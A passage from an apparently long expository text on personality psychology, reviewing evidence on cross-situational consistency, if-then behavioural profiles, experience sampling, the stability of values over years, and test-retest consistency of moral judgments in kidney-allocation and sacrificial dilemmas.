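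Averaging therefore does not support the strong form of the everyday belief. People who call a boy honest often mean that he can be trusted with the money on the table now, but Epstein's method only justifies a prediction about how he will compare with others over a term. Funder thinks we usually want the longer view, for instance when choosing a roommate or an employee. He may be right about roommates, but someone choosing a treasurer also has reason to care whether the candidate would steal on a single occasion.

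### When the correlations are not equal

The derivation assumed that all tests have equal variances and that every pair correlates equally. Rescaling the scores makes the variances equal. The formula for two averages still holds when the correlations differ, as long as the average correlation within each set of tests equals the average correlation between the two sets. But if the tests in one set correlate more with each other than with those in the other set, the formula gives too high a correlation between the two averages.

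Honesty tests violate the assumption in just this way, because two copying tests agree much better than a copying test and a stealing test. Suppose that two observations of the same kind correlate at *t*, which stands for temporal stability, and two observations of different kinds correlate at *c*, for cross-situational consistency. If we average *k* observations of one kind and compare them with *k* observations of another, the correlation is

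$$\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)t}$$

and however many observations we add, it never rises above *c*/*t*. If we take 0.23 for *c* and 0.79 for *t*, the limit is 0.29. Watching a boy mark his own papers a thousand times would show very accurately whether he copies answers, but it would barely improve a guess about whether he steals.

The correlation of 0.73 therefore requires nine different kinds of test in each set, rather than nine repetitions of the copying test. The dispute that followed depends on this difference between averaging over situations and averaging over occasions.

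### Mischel and Peake's rejoinder

Mischel and Philip Peake replied to Epstein in 1982 with data on 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They measured conscientiousness through 19 kinds of behaviour, such as attending lectures, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room. They observed each behaviour repeatedly, so they could calculate both temporal stability and cross-situational consistency, with and without averaging over occasions.

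| Average correlation | Single observations | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at different times | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Different behaviours | 0.08 | 0.13 |

As Epstein had predicted, averaging increased temporal stability, which more than doubled. Students who were punctual for lectures one week tended to be punctual in other weeks. But their punctuality was a very weak predictor of how tidy their rooms were, even after averaging had removed much of the chance variation.

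Dividing the correlation of 0.13 by the reliability of the averages, 0.65, gives a rough estimate of what the correlation would be if the researchers had observed each behaviour an unlimited number of times. The result is 0.20, so poor measurement cannot explain why the correlations were so low unless the figures themselves are badly off, which is possible with 63 students at one college.

Mischel and Peake also objected that averaging over situations bypasses the question in dispute, which was whether people behave consistently across situations. A score that merges the situations no longer shows this. For example, one girl might copy answers but never take money, while a boy might take money but never copy answers. Their average honesty could be identical and perfectly stable from year to year, yet a teacher who knew only the averages could not tell which of them was more likely to cheat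 on an exam.

Diener and Larsen (1984) report in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* that Mischel and Peake thought people believe so firmly in traits because they observe real stability over time and mistake it for consistency across situations. Someone who correctly observes that a colleague arrives early every Monday may start calling her conscientious and expect her to keep tidy files, though that expectation has only weak support.

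### Epstein's answer

Epstein replied that Mischel and Peake should have averaged across different behaviours, because a broad trait by definition shows itself in many kinds of behaviour. They had instead averaged many observations of the same behaviour and then compared one behaviour with another. Epstein likened a single behaviour, such as keeping a tidy room, to one question in an intelligence test. It reflects the broad trait weakly and has many causes of its own, such as a roommate's habits. Repeating one question many times would not make it an adequate test of intelligence.

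Epstein's argument holds arithmetically. If different behaviours correlate at 0.13, the averaging formula predicts that the averages of two sets of 19 behaviours would correlate at 0.74. By 1985 Epstein and Edward O'Brien had re-examined Hartshorne and May's data and several other classic studies that situationists often cited, and argued that combining enough situations revealed broad dispositions in all of them.

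But the same 0.13 also limits how well a broad trait can predict a single habit. Even a perfect measure of a student's general conscientiousness would correlate with one habit, such as keeping a tidy room, at no more than √0.13, or 0.36. That limit applies even though averaging over occasions has already removed much of the chance variation from the habit. Mischel and Peake were right that a person's conduct in one kind of situation poorly predicts conduct in another. Epstein was also right that a broad trait can still exist, and that enough varied observations will reveal it. The two claims are compatible, and most of the heated argument came from using the word "consistency" for both.

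Their remaining disagreement was about what counts as a trait. Hartshorne and May's children had traits of honesty if a trait only describes how honestly someone behaves on average, but not much of one if a trait must explain why a child returned a particular dime.

### Feelings are more consistent than conduct

How consistent people look also depends on what the researcher measures. Diener and Larsen had 42 students at the University of Illinois wear watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students recorded how they felt and what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen could then compare the same student at work and at leisure, alone and in company, and in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

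Single reports were rarely very consistent, but a student's average level of a feeling tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Over three weeks, the correlation was 0.79 for pleasant feelings and 0.81 for unpleasant ones. Some of this stability might have come from students habitually choosing high or low numbers, or trying to look good, so Diener and Larsen measured both tendencies. After they controlled for them, the correlations fell only to 0.76 and 0.77.

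These averages were much more consistent across situations than Mischel and Peake's measures of conscientiousness, though both studies averaged over many occasions. One likely reason is that Diener and Larsen compared the same feeling in different circumstances, whereas Mischel and Peake compared different acts. Cheerfulness at work and cheerfulness at a party are more alike than punctuality and tidiness. Another likely reason is that rewards and penalties affect conduct more directly than they affect moods. For example, a lecturer may mark students down for arriving late but not for keeping an untidy room.

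According to the textbook, how loudly people talk and how much they gesture stay fairly consistent across settings, but behaviour aimed at a goal, such as impressing somebody, depends more on the situation. Cheating in a test and helping a stranger are both aimed at goals. On this account, we should expect the behaviour that matters most to whether people live by their values to be among the least consistent.

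Diener and Larsen also found that people who were more consistent across one pair of situations tended to be more consistent across others. If this holds for honesty, a minority of children could have behaved much the same on every test even though the average correlation was 0.23. But this is risky to assume, because 42 students' reports of their feelings are poor evidence about how thousands of children behave when tempted to cheat.

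### How the dispute ended

Funder wrote in 2009 that the debate had ended as a serious scientific conversation decades before, and that traits are real and their effects on behaviour are too large to dismiss. He relies on the comparison with situational effects and on reviews that link personality measures to important outcomes in people's lives. These outcomes suit his case because a career or a marriage is the product of many acts, and traits predict average behaviour better than they predict single acts. He also rejects the idea that evidence for the influence of persons must count against the influence of situations, or the reverse.

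William Fleeson, who later collected extensive data on how much people vary from one moment to the next, concludes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that both sides were right. The schoolchildren's results fit this conclusion better than the view that the trait side won, because 0.23, 0.41 and 0.73 can all describe the same children, and only 0.73 would reassure someone who believes that character is stable.

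Funder also opposes the compromise of replacing global traits with narrow ones, such as honesty when marking one's own papers. Narrower traits predict better, but he thinks they explain less, and at the extreme they explain nothing. Saying that a boy copies from answer keys because he tends to copy from answer keys only restates the behavior. A broad trait lets us predict other behavior, such as whether the boy will also keep the dime, though the prediction may be wrong.

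This is a fair warning against inventing traits at will, but it undervalues the narrow habits that Hartshorne and May found. They discovered that a child who copied answers once would do so again months later, which could have turned out otherwise. Knowing about this habit is also more useful than knowing how honest the child is in general to a teacher deciding whether to leave the answer key on the desk.

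## Children at a summer camp and adults reporting through the day

Narrow habits, such as copying from answer keys but never stealing, may together form a pattern characteristic of one child. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright reported that such patterns can last. Over six weeks at a summer camp, children who were aggressive mainly when other children teased them tended to show the same pattern each time the researchers checked. William Fleeson later asked adults to report on their own behaviour several times a day. Their behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but each person's weekly average barely changed.

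### What the observers recorded

The camp was for children with behavioural problems, and the analysis covered 53 of them. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report that the children were aged 7 to 13 and were observed for an average of 167 hours each, or about four hours a day.

Earlier researchers had mostly sorted situations by place or activity, such as the playground or an arithmetic test. A habit tied to the camp's woodwork room would say little about a child anywhere else, so the team looked for features that recur in many places. They asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, and collected the qualifications people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The team settled on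 five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- another child made friendly contact
- an adult praised the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with "time out" from the group's activity

For each situation, the observers recorded how often the child responded in particular ways, including verbal aggression, compliance, whining and friendly talk.

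### How a pattern can be stable

An if–then profile is a person's stable pattern of responding differently to different situations. For example, a boy might swear at other children if they tease him but do as he is told if an adult warns him.

Nearly all children are probably more aggressive when teased than when praised, so most raw profiles would look alike and would recur for reasons unrelated to the individual child. The researchers therefore standardised the scores. For each situation, they subtracted the group's average rate of aggression from the child's rate and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the children differed. A score of 0 means that the child was as aggressive as the average child in that situation, and a score of 1 means that the child was one standard deviation above the average.

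They then split each child's encounters into two separate sets, made a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. The table shows this for two imaginary children.

| Verbal aggression | Nora, first set | Nora, second set | Leo, first set | Leo, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teased by a child | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Approached by a child | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Praised by an adult | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
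| Warned by an adult | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Punished by an adult | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Nora becomes aggressive when children tease her, and Leo when adults warn him. Averaging over situations would hide this difference, because their averages are the same. Correlating each child's two profiles across the five situations, rather than across a group of people, gives 0.95 for Nora and 0.94 for Leo. Each child's behaviour varies a lot between situations, but the pattern is nearly the same in both profiles.

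Nora is far more aggressive than Leo when teased and far less aggressive when warned. In a camp full of children like these, cross-situational consistency would be low, even though a counsellor who knew them could predict each child's behaviour well.

The real children were less regular. Mischel and Shoda show the profiles of two of them. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when warned by an adult, but below average when another child approached him in a friendly way, and his two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way, and his profiles correlated at 0.49. Five situations are very few for a correlation. If the profiles were pure noise, about one child in five would still reach 0.49 by luck, and about one in fifty would reach 0.89. So the evidence is in the averages for the whole group:

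| Behaviour | Average profile stability, all five situations | Three unpleasant situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly, helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |

(The researchers could not calculate the missing figure, because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after praise from an adult.)

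If children differed only in their general level of a behaviour, and everything else was chance, these correlations should average about zero. All four in the middle column are reliably above zero. In the last column, the figures for whining and friendly talk could be due to chance.

These stabilities are modest. Two profiles that correlate at 0.47 share about 22 per cent of their variation, and for friendly talk, at 0.19, the figure is about 4 per cent. Chance variation in each half of the records lowers these correlations, just as it lowered those between single honesty tests. A girl who was equally friendly in all five situations would also have a profile stability close to zero, because the only variation in her profile would be noise. The 0.19 may therefore come from erratic children, from steady ones, or from both.

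The children were also with the same peers all summer, so a boy who seemed to react to teasing in general may have been reacting to one bully. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to observe the children outside the camp, around different people.

Even so, the study includes repeated observations of the same people in the same kind of situation, which Doris's theory of local traits lacked. It also suggests that these kinds of situation can be fairly broad. A child may respond to teasing in a similar way at lunch, in the cabin and by the lake.

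### People who think they are consistent

Mischel and Shoda also returned to the 63 Carleton College students whose punctuality barely predicted how tidy their rooms were. In 1974 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen had proposed that people who call themselves consistent are more consistent across situations. The Carleton students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if–then profiles correlated at nearly 0.5 over time, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability.

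Mischel and Shoda conclude that people's sense of their own consistency has a real basis, but not the broad consistency psychologists had looked for. But the finding comes from a reanalysis of a small dataset, so it needs independent replication.

### The cognitive-affective theory

The theory that Mischel and Shoda built on these results describes a personality as a network of mental units of five kinds:

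1. ways of categorising oneself, other people and events
2. expectations and beliefs
3. feelings
4. goals and values
5. skills and plans for action

A feature of a situation activates some units, which activate or suppress others, and this leads the person to act. People differ in how readily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. The connections stay much the same over time, but different parts of the network are active in different situations.

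Suppose Leo takes a warning from an adult as a humiliation. He expects to lose the others' respect if he backs down, so he gets angry and shouts. Nora hears the same warning as an ordinary instruction and obeys, but she takes teasing as a sign that nobody likes her. Both children may value respect equally. According to the theory, people with the same values can respond differently to the same situation, and a person's behavior can change from one situation to another while their values stay the same.

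According to the theory, therefore, a change in behaviour does not imply a change in values. But the observers at the camp recorded only what the children did, so the study does not directly show that their goals stayed the same. Like Webber's account of competing inclinations, the theory can also be fitted to any profile after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how a child interprets warnings and then predict his behaviour with a new adult in a new place.

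Mischel and Shoda count moods as situations. By that definition, Romo, the imaginary man who rescues strangers only when he is cheerful, has an if–then profile as much as Leo does.

### Fleeson's reports through the day

The camp study needed a large team of observers. Fleeson instead used experience sampling, in which participants report on themselves at intervals during ordinary life. His participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day on scales from 1 to 7. The ratings covered five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect.

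In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson summarises this work and reports that the typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages varied from each other. Behaviour also changed about as much as mood, which most people consider a prime example of something that comes and goes. In *How Stable, Really?*, Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022) quote a later paper in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher write that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

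In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) asked 54 employees at an Italian research centre to report on the previous half hour three times each working day for six weeks. From the counts they published, one can work out how well each report predicted the next, three hours later. Employees who rated their extraversion at or above the group's median did so again in the next report 64 per cent of the time. Those who rated it below the median rose to that level 56 per cent of the time, so one rating of extraversion was little help in predicting the next. Agreeableness was more consistent, and the corresponding figures were 75 and 53 per cent. The employees also wore sensors that registered whom they were facing, and their agreeableness tended to move towards that of the colleagues they met.

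Yet Fleeson found that people's average behaviour in one week correlated at around 0.9 with their average in another. He therefore describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states, which shows how often a person acts at each level of the trait. The centre of the distribution is the person's average behaviour, and its width is how much that behaviour varies.

For example, suppose Ruth's extraversion averages 4.5 and Sam's 3.5, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. If an observer picks one moment from Ruth's week and one from Sam's, Ruth will be acting more extraverted about 72 per cent of the time. If the observer instead compares their averages over 35 separate moments each, Ruth's will be higher practically every time.

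Fleeson's correlation of 0.9 is what averaging should produce if each person has a steady average level and otherwise varies more or less at random. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which differences between people made up 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary reports. With five reports a day, the averaging formula from the honesty tests gives weekly correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 for shares of that size.

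The share of variation that lies between people differs from study to study. In Bauditz and colleagues' own everyday sample of 1,596 people, it was 48 to 58 per cent. In a ten-day study, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, it was 54 to 67 per cent for thoughts and feelings related to a trait and 31 to 55 per cent for behaviour. The wording of the questions, the age of the participants and the time between reports could all affect it. So Fleeson's finding that most of the variation is within the person doesn't hold in every study.

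How much a person varies is also fairly stable. Among the older adults, the width of a person's distribution in one week correlated at 0.67 to 0.82 with its width in the next, while the correlation for the person's average was 0.93 to 0.96.

### Steady people or steady lives?

A stable weekly average does not show that a person behaves consistently across situations, because most people have the same job, household and friends from one week to the next. A receptionist who talks to visitors all day will have a high average for talkativeness every week, but she might say little if she became a night guard. Fleeson's correlations are evidence that behavior is stable over time in ordinary life, where it reflects both personality and routine.

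Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate the situations people encounter from the way they interpret them. They had 189 people take part in six weekly online discussions that followed a fixed procedure, so that everyone faced similar circumstances. Participants' interpretations of a session were still linked to their behaviour in it, with small to medium effects. In everyday life, some of these links were stronger, weaker or reversed depending on who people were with, where they were and what they were doing. This supports Mischel and Shoda's emphasis on interpretation, but it leaves open how much a person's stable average behaviour would change if they moved to a new job or household.

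Self-report adds other problems. A habit of picking high numbers could make averages look steadier than they are, though it made little difference in Diener and Larsen's data. The opposite error seems just as likely. A shy man who says a few words at a meeting may rate himself as very talkative because he is comparing himself with his usual self. Ratings like this would make people look more changeable and more alike than they are. Gori and colleagues, who prompted two students about twice an hour for a week, found that trait ratings varied slightly more than mood ratings. But each trait score used only one or two items, while each mood score combined nine or ten, and scores built from fewer items are noisier.

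Fleeson's distributions describe behaviour but don't explain it. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) adds an explanatory part to each trait, the mechanisms by which people react differently to situations. This brings the trait view close to the cognitive-affective theory. The two now differ mainly in whether a researcher starts from a person's average or from the profile around it.

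### Dividing up the variance

If several people report on themselves in the same set of situations, a researcher can divide the variation in their answers into parts. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, reviews studies of this kind and illustrates the method with three people's anxiety in three situations:

| | Giving a speech | First date | Funeral | Average |
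|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The person part is how far each person's average lies from the overall average of 5.9. The situation part is how far each situation's average lies from it. The person-by-situation part is what is left in each cell once both have been taken into account:

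$$\text{P×S} = X_{ij} - P_i - S_j + M$$

Here *X* is one person's score in one situation, *P* is that person's average, *S* is the situation's average and *M* is the overall average. For Person 1 at a funeral, this gives 9 − 6.7 − 7.3 + 5.9 = 0.9. She is anxious in general, and funerals make most people anxious, but she is 0.9 points more anxious there than one would expect from those two facts. When these deviations are squared and added up over the whole table, about 9 per cent of the variation is due to persons, 41 per cent to situations and 50 per cent to the combination of the two.

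The person-by-situation part corresponds to the if–then profiles from the camp. In larger studies it is often at least as big as the person part:

| What people rated | Person | Situation | Person-by-situation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad traits, self and peer reports | about 20% | about 12% | about 20% | about 48% |
| Five broad traits, self-reports only | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% | about 64% |
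| Anxiety in named situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% | 68% |
| Anxiety provoked by other group members | 15% | 3% | 37% | 45% |

In the first row, a person's general behavior accounts for about a fifth of the variance. Adding the person's particular reactions to particular situations would double that. This is the best quantitative case for if–then profiles, but only if the reactions recur. When each person answers only once, a lasting reaction to funerals can look exactly like the effect of a bad day when filling in the form, as it does in Lakey's small table.

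Lakey treats the remaining 48 per cent as error, meaning everything the investigator did not set out to measure. Some of it is chance, such as a careless answer. Some may have causes that the design missed, such as a sleepless night or whether the funeral was for a parent or a colleague's aunt, so the 48 per cent is not the share of behaviour that is random. Many of these ratings also concern situations that people only imagined, such as receiving a summons from the police, and people may describe their behaviour as more consistent than it would be.

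### Everyday moral behaviour

None of these figures measures honesty or kindness, and the results for extraversion may not apply to either. Bauditz and colleagues report that, of the five broad traits, extraversion changes most from moment to moment, while agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, changes comparatively little.

In *Virtues in action*, Bleidorn and Denissen followed 83 working mothers and fathers for ten days and collected 4,342 reports on how they were behaving as parents and at work. How much virtue each parent expressed varied widely from one report to the next, much as extraversion had for Fleeson's participants. *Experience sampling, compassion, and eudaimonia* reports considerable consistency in compassion, though situations also affected it. Participants' momentary reports of compassion and of living well predicted whether they donated money they had won in a task,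 while standard questionnaires did not. This is encouraging because donating is an act and not another self-description, but it is a single decision.

Most people want to seem good, so self-reports are especially doubtful here. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) avoided them by having 186 people wear a pocket device that recorded 30 or 50 seconds of sound every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Three coders listened to each of the 19,063 clips in which the wearer spoke. They noted 14 kinds of behaviour, including good ones such as thanking, apologising and comforting, and bad ones such as bragging, blaming and condescending.

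As a benchmark for stability, the researchers used habits of speech with no moral content, such as how often a person uses articles and prepositions. Individual differences in moral behaviour were about as stable as differences in these habits. The philosopher John Doris is one of the authors, and the result is compatible with his theory of local traits, because two weekends at home with the same partner are much the same situation.

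Coders agreed almost perfectly on apologies (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), moderately on offers of help (0.51), and hardly at all on pessimism (0.10). When participants wore the device on two weekends, the same assistants coded both, so an assistant who had found somebody rude in the first set of clips may have been more likely to hear rudeness in the second. Of the 186 people, 102 were women with breast cancer and their partners, who may have had unusually many occasions for sympathy.

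The method also misses acts that are silent or rare. Bollich and colleagues give the examples of cheating on a test and rescuing a drowning child, the kinds of act people usually have in mind when they ask whether somebody has good values. Experience sampling has a similar gap, since few participants will face an authority who orders them to hurt a stranger in ten ordinary days. These studies show that people differ consistently in how much everyday kindness they express, and the obedience experiments show how far a rare situation can push people. Nobody has recorded the same people in both, so it is unknown whether those who comfort and thank others most from week to week would also be the most likely to refuse at 150 volts.

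## Values over years and moral judgments over weeks

The camp observers and Fleeson's participants recorded behaviour. When psychologists instead ask adults what matters to them, the answers stay in much the same order for years. But when researchers ask people to judge the same moral case twice within a week or two, a fair number contradict their first answer.

### Schwartz's ten values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a list of ten basic values that people in many cultures recognise. Most research on the stability of values now uses his list.

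| Group | Value | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | To think and act independently |
| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success that others can see |
| | Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and a stable society |
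| | Conformity | Not to upset others or break rules |
| | Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values support each other, and opposite ones conflict, so it is hard to pursue power and universalism in the same act. Benevolence, as he defines it, covers mainly family, friends and colleagues. Concern for a stranger slumped in a doorway belongs more to universalism, so knowing that a seminary student ranked benevolence first would not help much in predicting whether he would stop for the man in the alley.

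The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values without asking about them directly. It describes people in a sentence or two, such as somebody who thinks it important to be rich, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. A value's score is the average rating of its portraits. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers often subtract a respondent's average over all the portraits from each score. A woman who averages 4 overall and gives security a 5 then scores 1 on security, while a man who averages 5 and gives it 5.5 scores 0.5. The adjusted scores show that security stands out more among her priorities, even though he rated it higher.

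### Ranks that last for years

Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and others have used this questionnaire to follow people of different ages. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 382 pupils up to six times over two years, starting at age ten. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues gave 465 high-school students a revised version that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 young adults three times, four years apart.

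| Ages | People | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 382 | 0.57 |
| 15 to 18 | 465 | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| 20 to 24 | 270 | 0.69 |
| 24 to 28 | the same 270 | 0.77 |
| 20 to 28 | the same 270 | 0.66 |

(The 0.57 and the 0.66 are the figures that researchers later compared with language models.)

A coefficient of 0.66 means that if we pick two of these young adults at random, the one who cared more about a given value at 20 will still care more about it at 28 nearly three times out of four. The coefficients are lower for 15-to-18-year-olds than for younger children, perhaps partly because narrower values are harder to measure reliably.

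Part of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error, and the three adult correlations allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that a share ρ of the variance in the scores reflects lasting differences between people and the rest is temporary. Any two sets of scores then correlate at ρ times the true stability *s*. Suppose also that the true stability over eight years is the product of the two four-year stabilities. Then

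$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}} = \frac{\rho s_{12}\cdot\rho s_{23}}{\rho s_{12}s_{23}} = \rho = \frac{0.69 \times 0.77}{0.66} \approx 0.81$$

and the true eight-year stability is 0.66 divided by 0.81, or about 0.82. The sociologist David Heise published this method in 1969. It is approximate here because the inputs are averages over ten values, and it counts a real change that soon reverses as error. Still, it suggests that the raw 0.66 makes adults' values look less stable than they are. A very short personality questionnaire gives a useful comparison. Gori and colleagues report that people's scores on it correlate at only 0.62 to 0.77 after six weeks, when their personalities can hardly have changed much.

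Personality traits are about as stable as values. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. For intervals of about seven years, they estimated stability at 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* also found that the rank-order stability of values over three years was nearly as high as that of traits. Traits can change more over much longer intervals. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence with their traits 50 years later and found both lasting similarities and substantial change.

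Average levels also changed. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* found that self-enhancement and openness to change became more important between the ages of 10 and 12. By contrast, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that materialism and "unmitigated self-interest" declined over three years among its adult participants.

The study of 15-to-18-year-olds also measured ipsative stability, which is how consistently each student ordered their own values over time. On average, a student's profile of 19 values correlated at 0.66 with the same student's later profile. But part of this agreement comes from an order that most people share, such as putting benevolence well above power. When Vecchione and colleagues looked only at how each student differed from the typical profile, the correlation fell to 0.45. Most students kept a consistent order, though some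 changed much more than others.

### How well stated values predict behaviour

In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared each of the ten values with behaviour that expresses it. They found strong links for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social norms hide the effect of some values. If nearly everyone in an office helps a colleague who asks, how much each person values helping has little effect on who helps.

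Benevolence is among the values most weakly linked to behaviour, which makes it hard to infer kindness from a questionnaire. The strong links are also overstated, because Bardi and Schwartz relied on people's ratings of behaviour, and someone who thinks of himself as adventurous may report both valuing adventure and having adventures.

Attitudes towards a particular thing, such as a political candidate, are narrower than values and should predict behaviour better. In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies of attitudes and later behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. In the dispute over traits, psychologists disagreed about whether correlations of about this size were small.

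### Choosing between kidney patients

A moral judgment applies a person's values to a case, and stating it doesn't require the sacrifice or willpower that acting on it might. If people's values are stable, we might expect them to give the same verdict on the same case a few days apart.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features:

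- child dependents
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours of work a week the patient could do afterwards
- alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

The researchers planned five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. To keep people from recognising them, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right.

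Two of the repeated comparisons were designed to be easy. In one, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B 10, but everything else favoured B, who had two children, no criminal record and six more years on the waiting list. In the hardest pair, each patient had the same number of advantages. One had waited nine years and had no criminal record. The other had waited seven years and had two convictions, but had twice as many dependents and would gain five more years of life.

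The analysis included only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. People who keep returning and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the whole group might have been less consistent.

For each comparison between two patients, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each participant departed from their own more frequent choice. On average, participants did so 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often in the two easy ones.

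These percentages understate how inconsistent the answers were. A participant who chose A eight times and B twice scores 20 per cent, but two of those ten answers picked at random will disagree 36 per cent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six to ten presentations would score 34 to 38 per cent on average, rather than 50 per cent, because the score counts whichever answer turns out to be less common. On the comparison with the most changes, participants' scores were more than half as high as random choice would produce.

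An earlier study by the same group makes it unlikely that most of the changes were made by accident. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of two experiments, a window showed the 82 participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials on the repeated cases. Yet their answers matched their own usual choice only 86 to 88 per cent of the time in three controversial cases, compared with at least 99 per cent in three uncontroversial ones.

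### Legitimate change or noise

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of judgment from noise. A change is legitimate if, for example, a participant has thought more about the cases and come to believe that past crimes should not count. A change caused by tiredness or wandering attention is noise. The distinction matters to them because AI developers often train systems on people's judgments, and a system should follow legitimate changes and ignore noise.

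Participants changed their answers more on comparisons they found difficult, when they took longer to decide, and if they took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But the link with difficulty doesn't support this conclusion, because noise would produce it too. Their own measure of difficulty shows why. It assumes that a participant gives each feature *F* a fixed weight β and chooses according to

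$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two patients' values on each feature, and the sum measures how strongly the participant's weights favour A. If the sum is 2.75, the participant will choose B 6 per cent of the time. If it is 1.39, they will choose B 20 per cent of the time. The weights can be the same in every session, so people whose values never changed could produce the whole range of instability in the study, with their choices changing more often on the closer cases.

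A drift in the weights would be better evidence of real change. To look for drift, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. With noise alone, sessions two days apart would differ as much as sessions eight days apart. However, the correlation between elapsed time and agreement was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement had little to do with time. Some disagreement was inevitable because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights.

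Keswani and colleagues also split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the consistency of their fitted models. The 147 who were consistent on both relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were inconsistent on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave them. They report that the inconsistent group's measured shift grew strongly over the sessions (*r* = 0.74), but they define the shift as a running total that can never fall, so some growth was certain.

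It is hard to say which of these changes are legitimate. A participant who focuses more and more on years of life gained may have worked out what matters to him, or may be tired of reading eight lines about each patient. The researchers admit that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Unstable participants were also harder to predict. Models trained on individual participants' answers were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for people who were inconsistent on both measures than for those who were consistent on both.

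These were hypothetical choices by members of the public. Doctors who make such decisions professionally might be more consistent, and so might anyone whose decision would actually deny a patient a kidney.

### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used the more familiar dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. For example, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, or a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants rated six such actions on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"), and rated them again six to eight days later.

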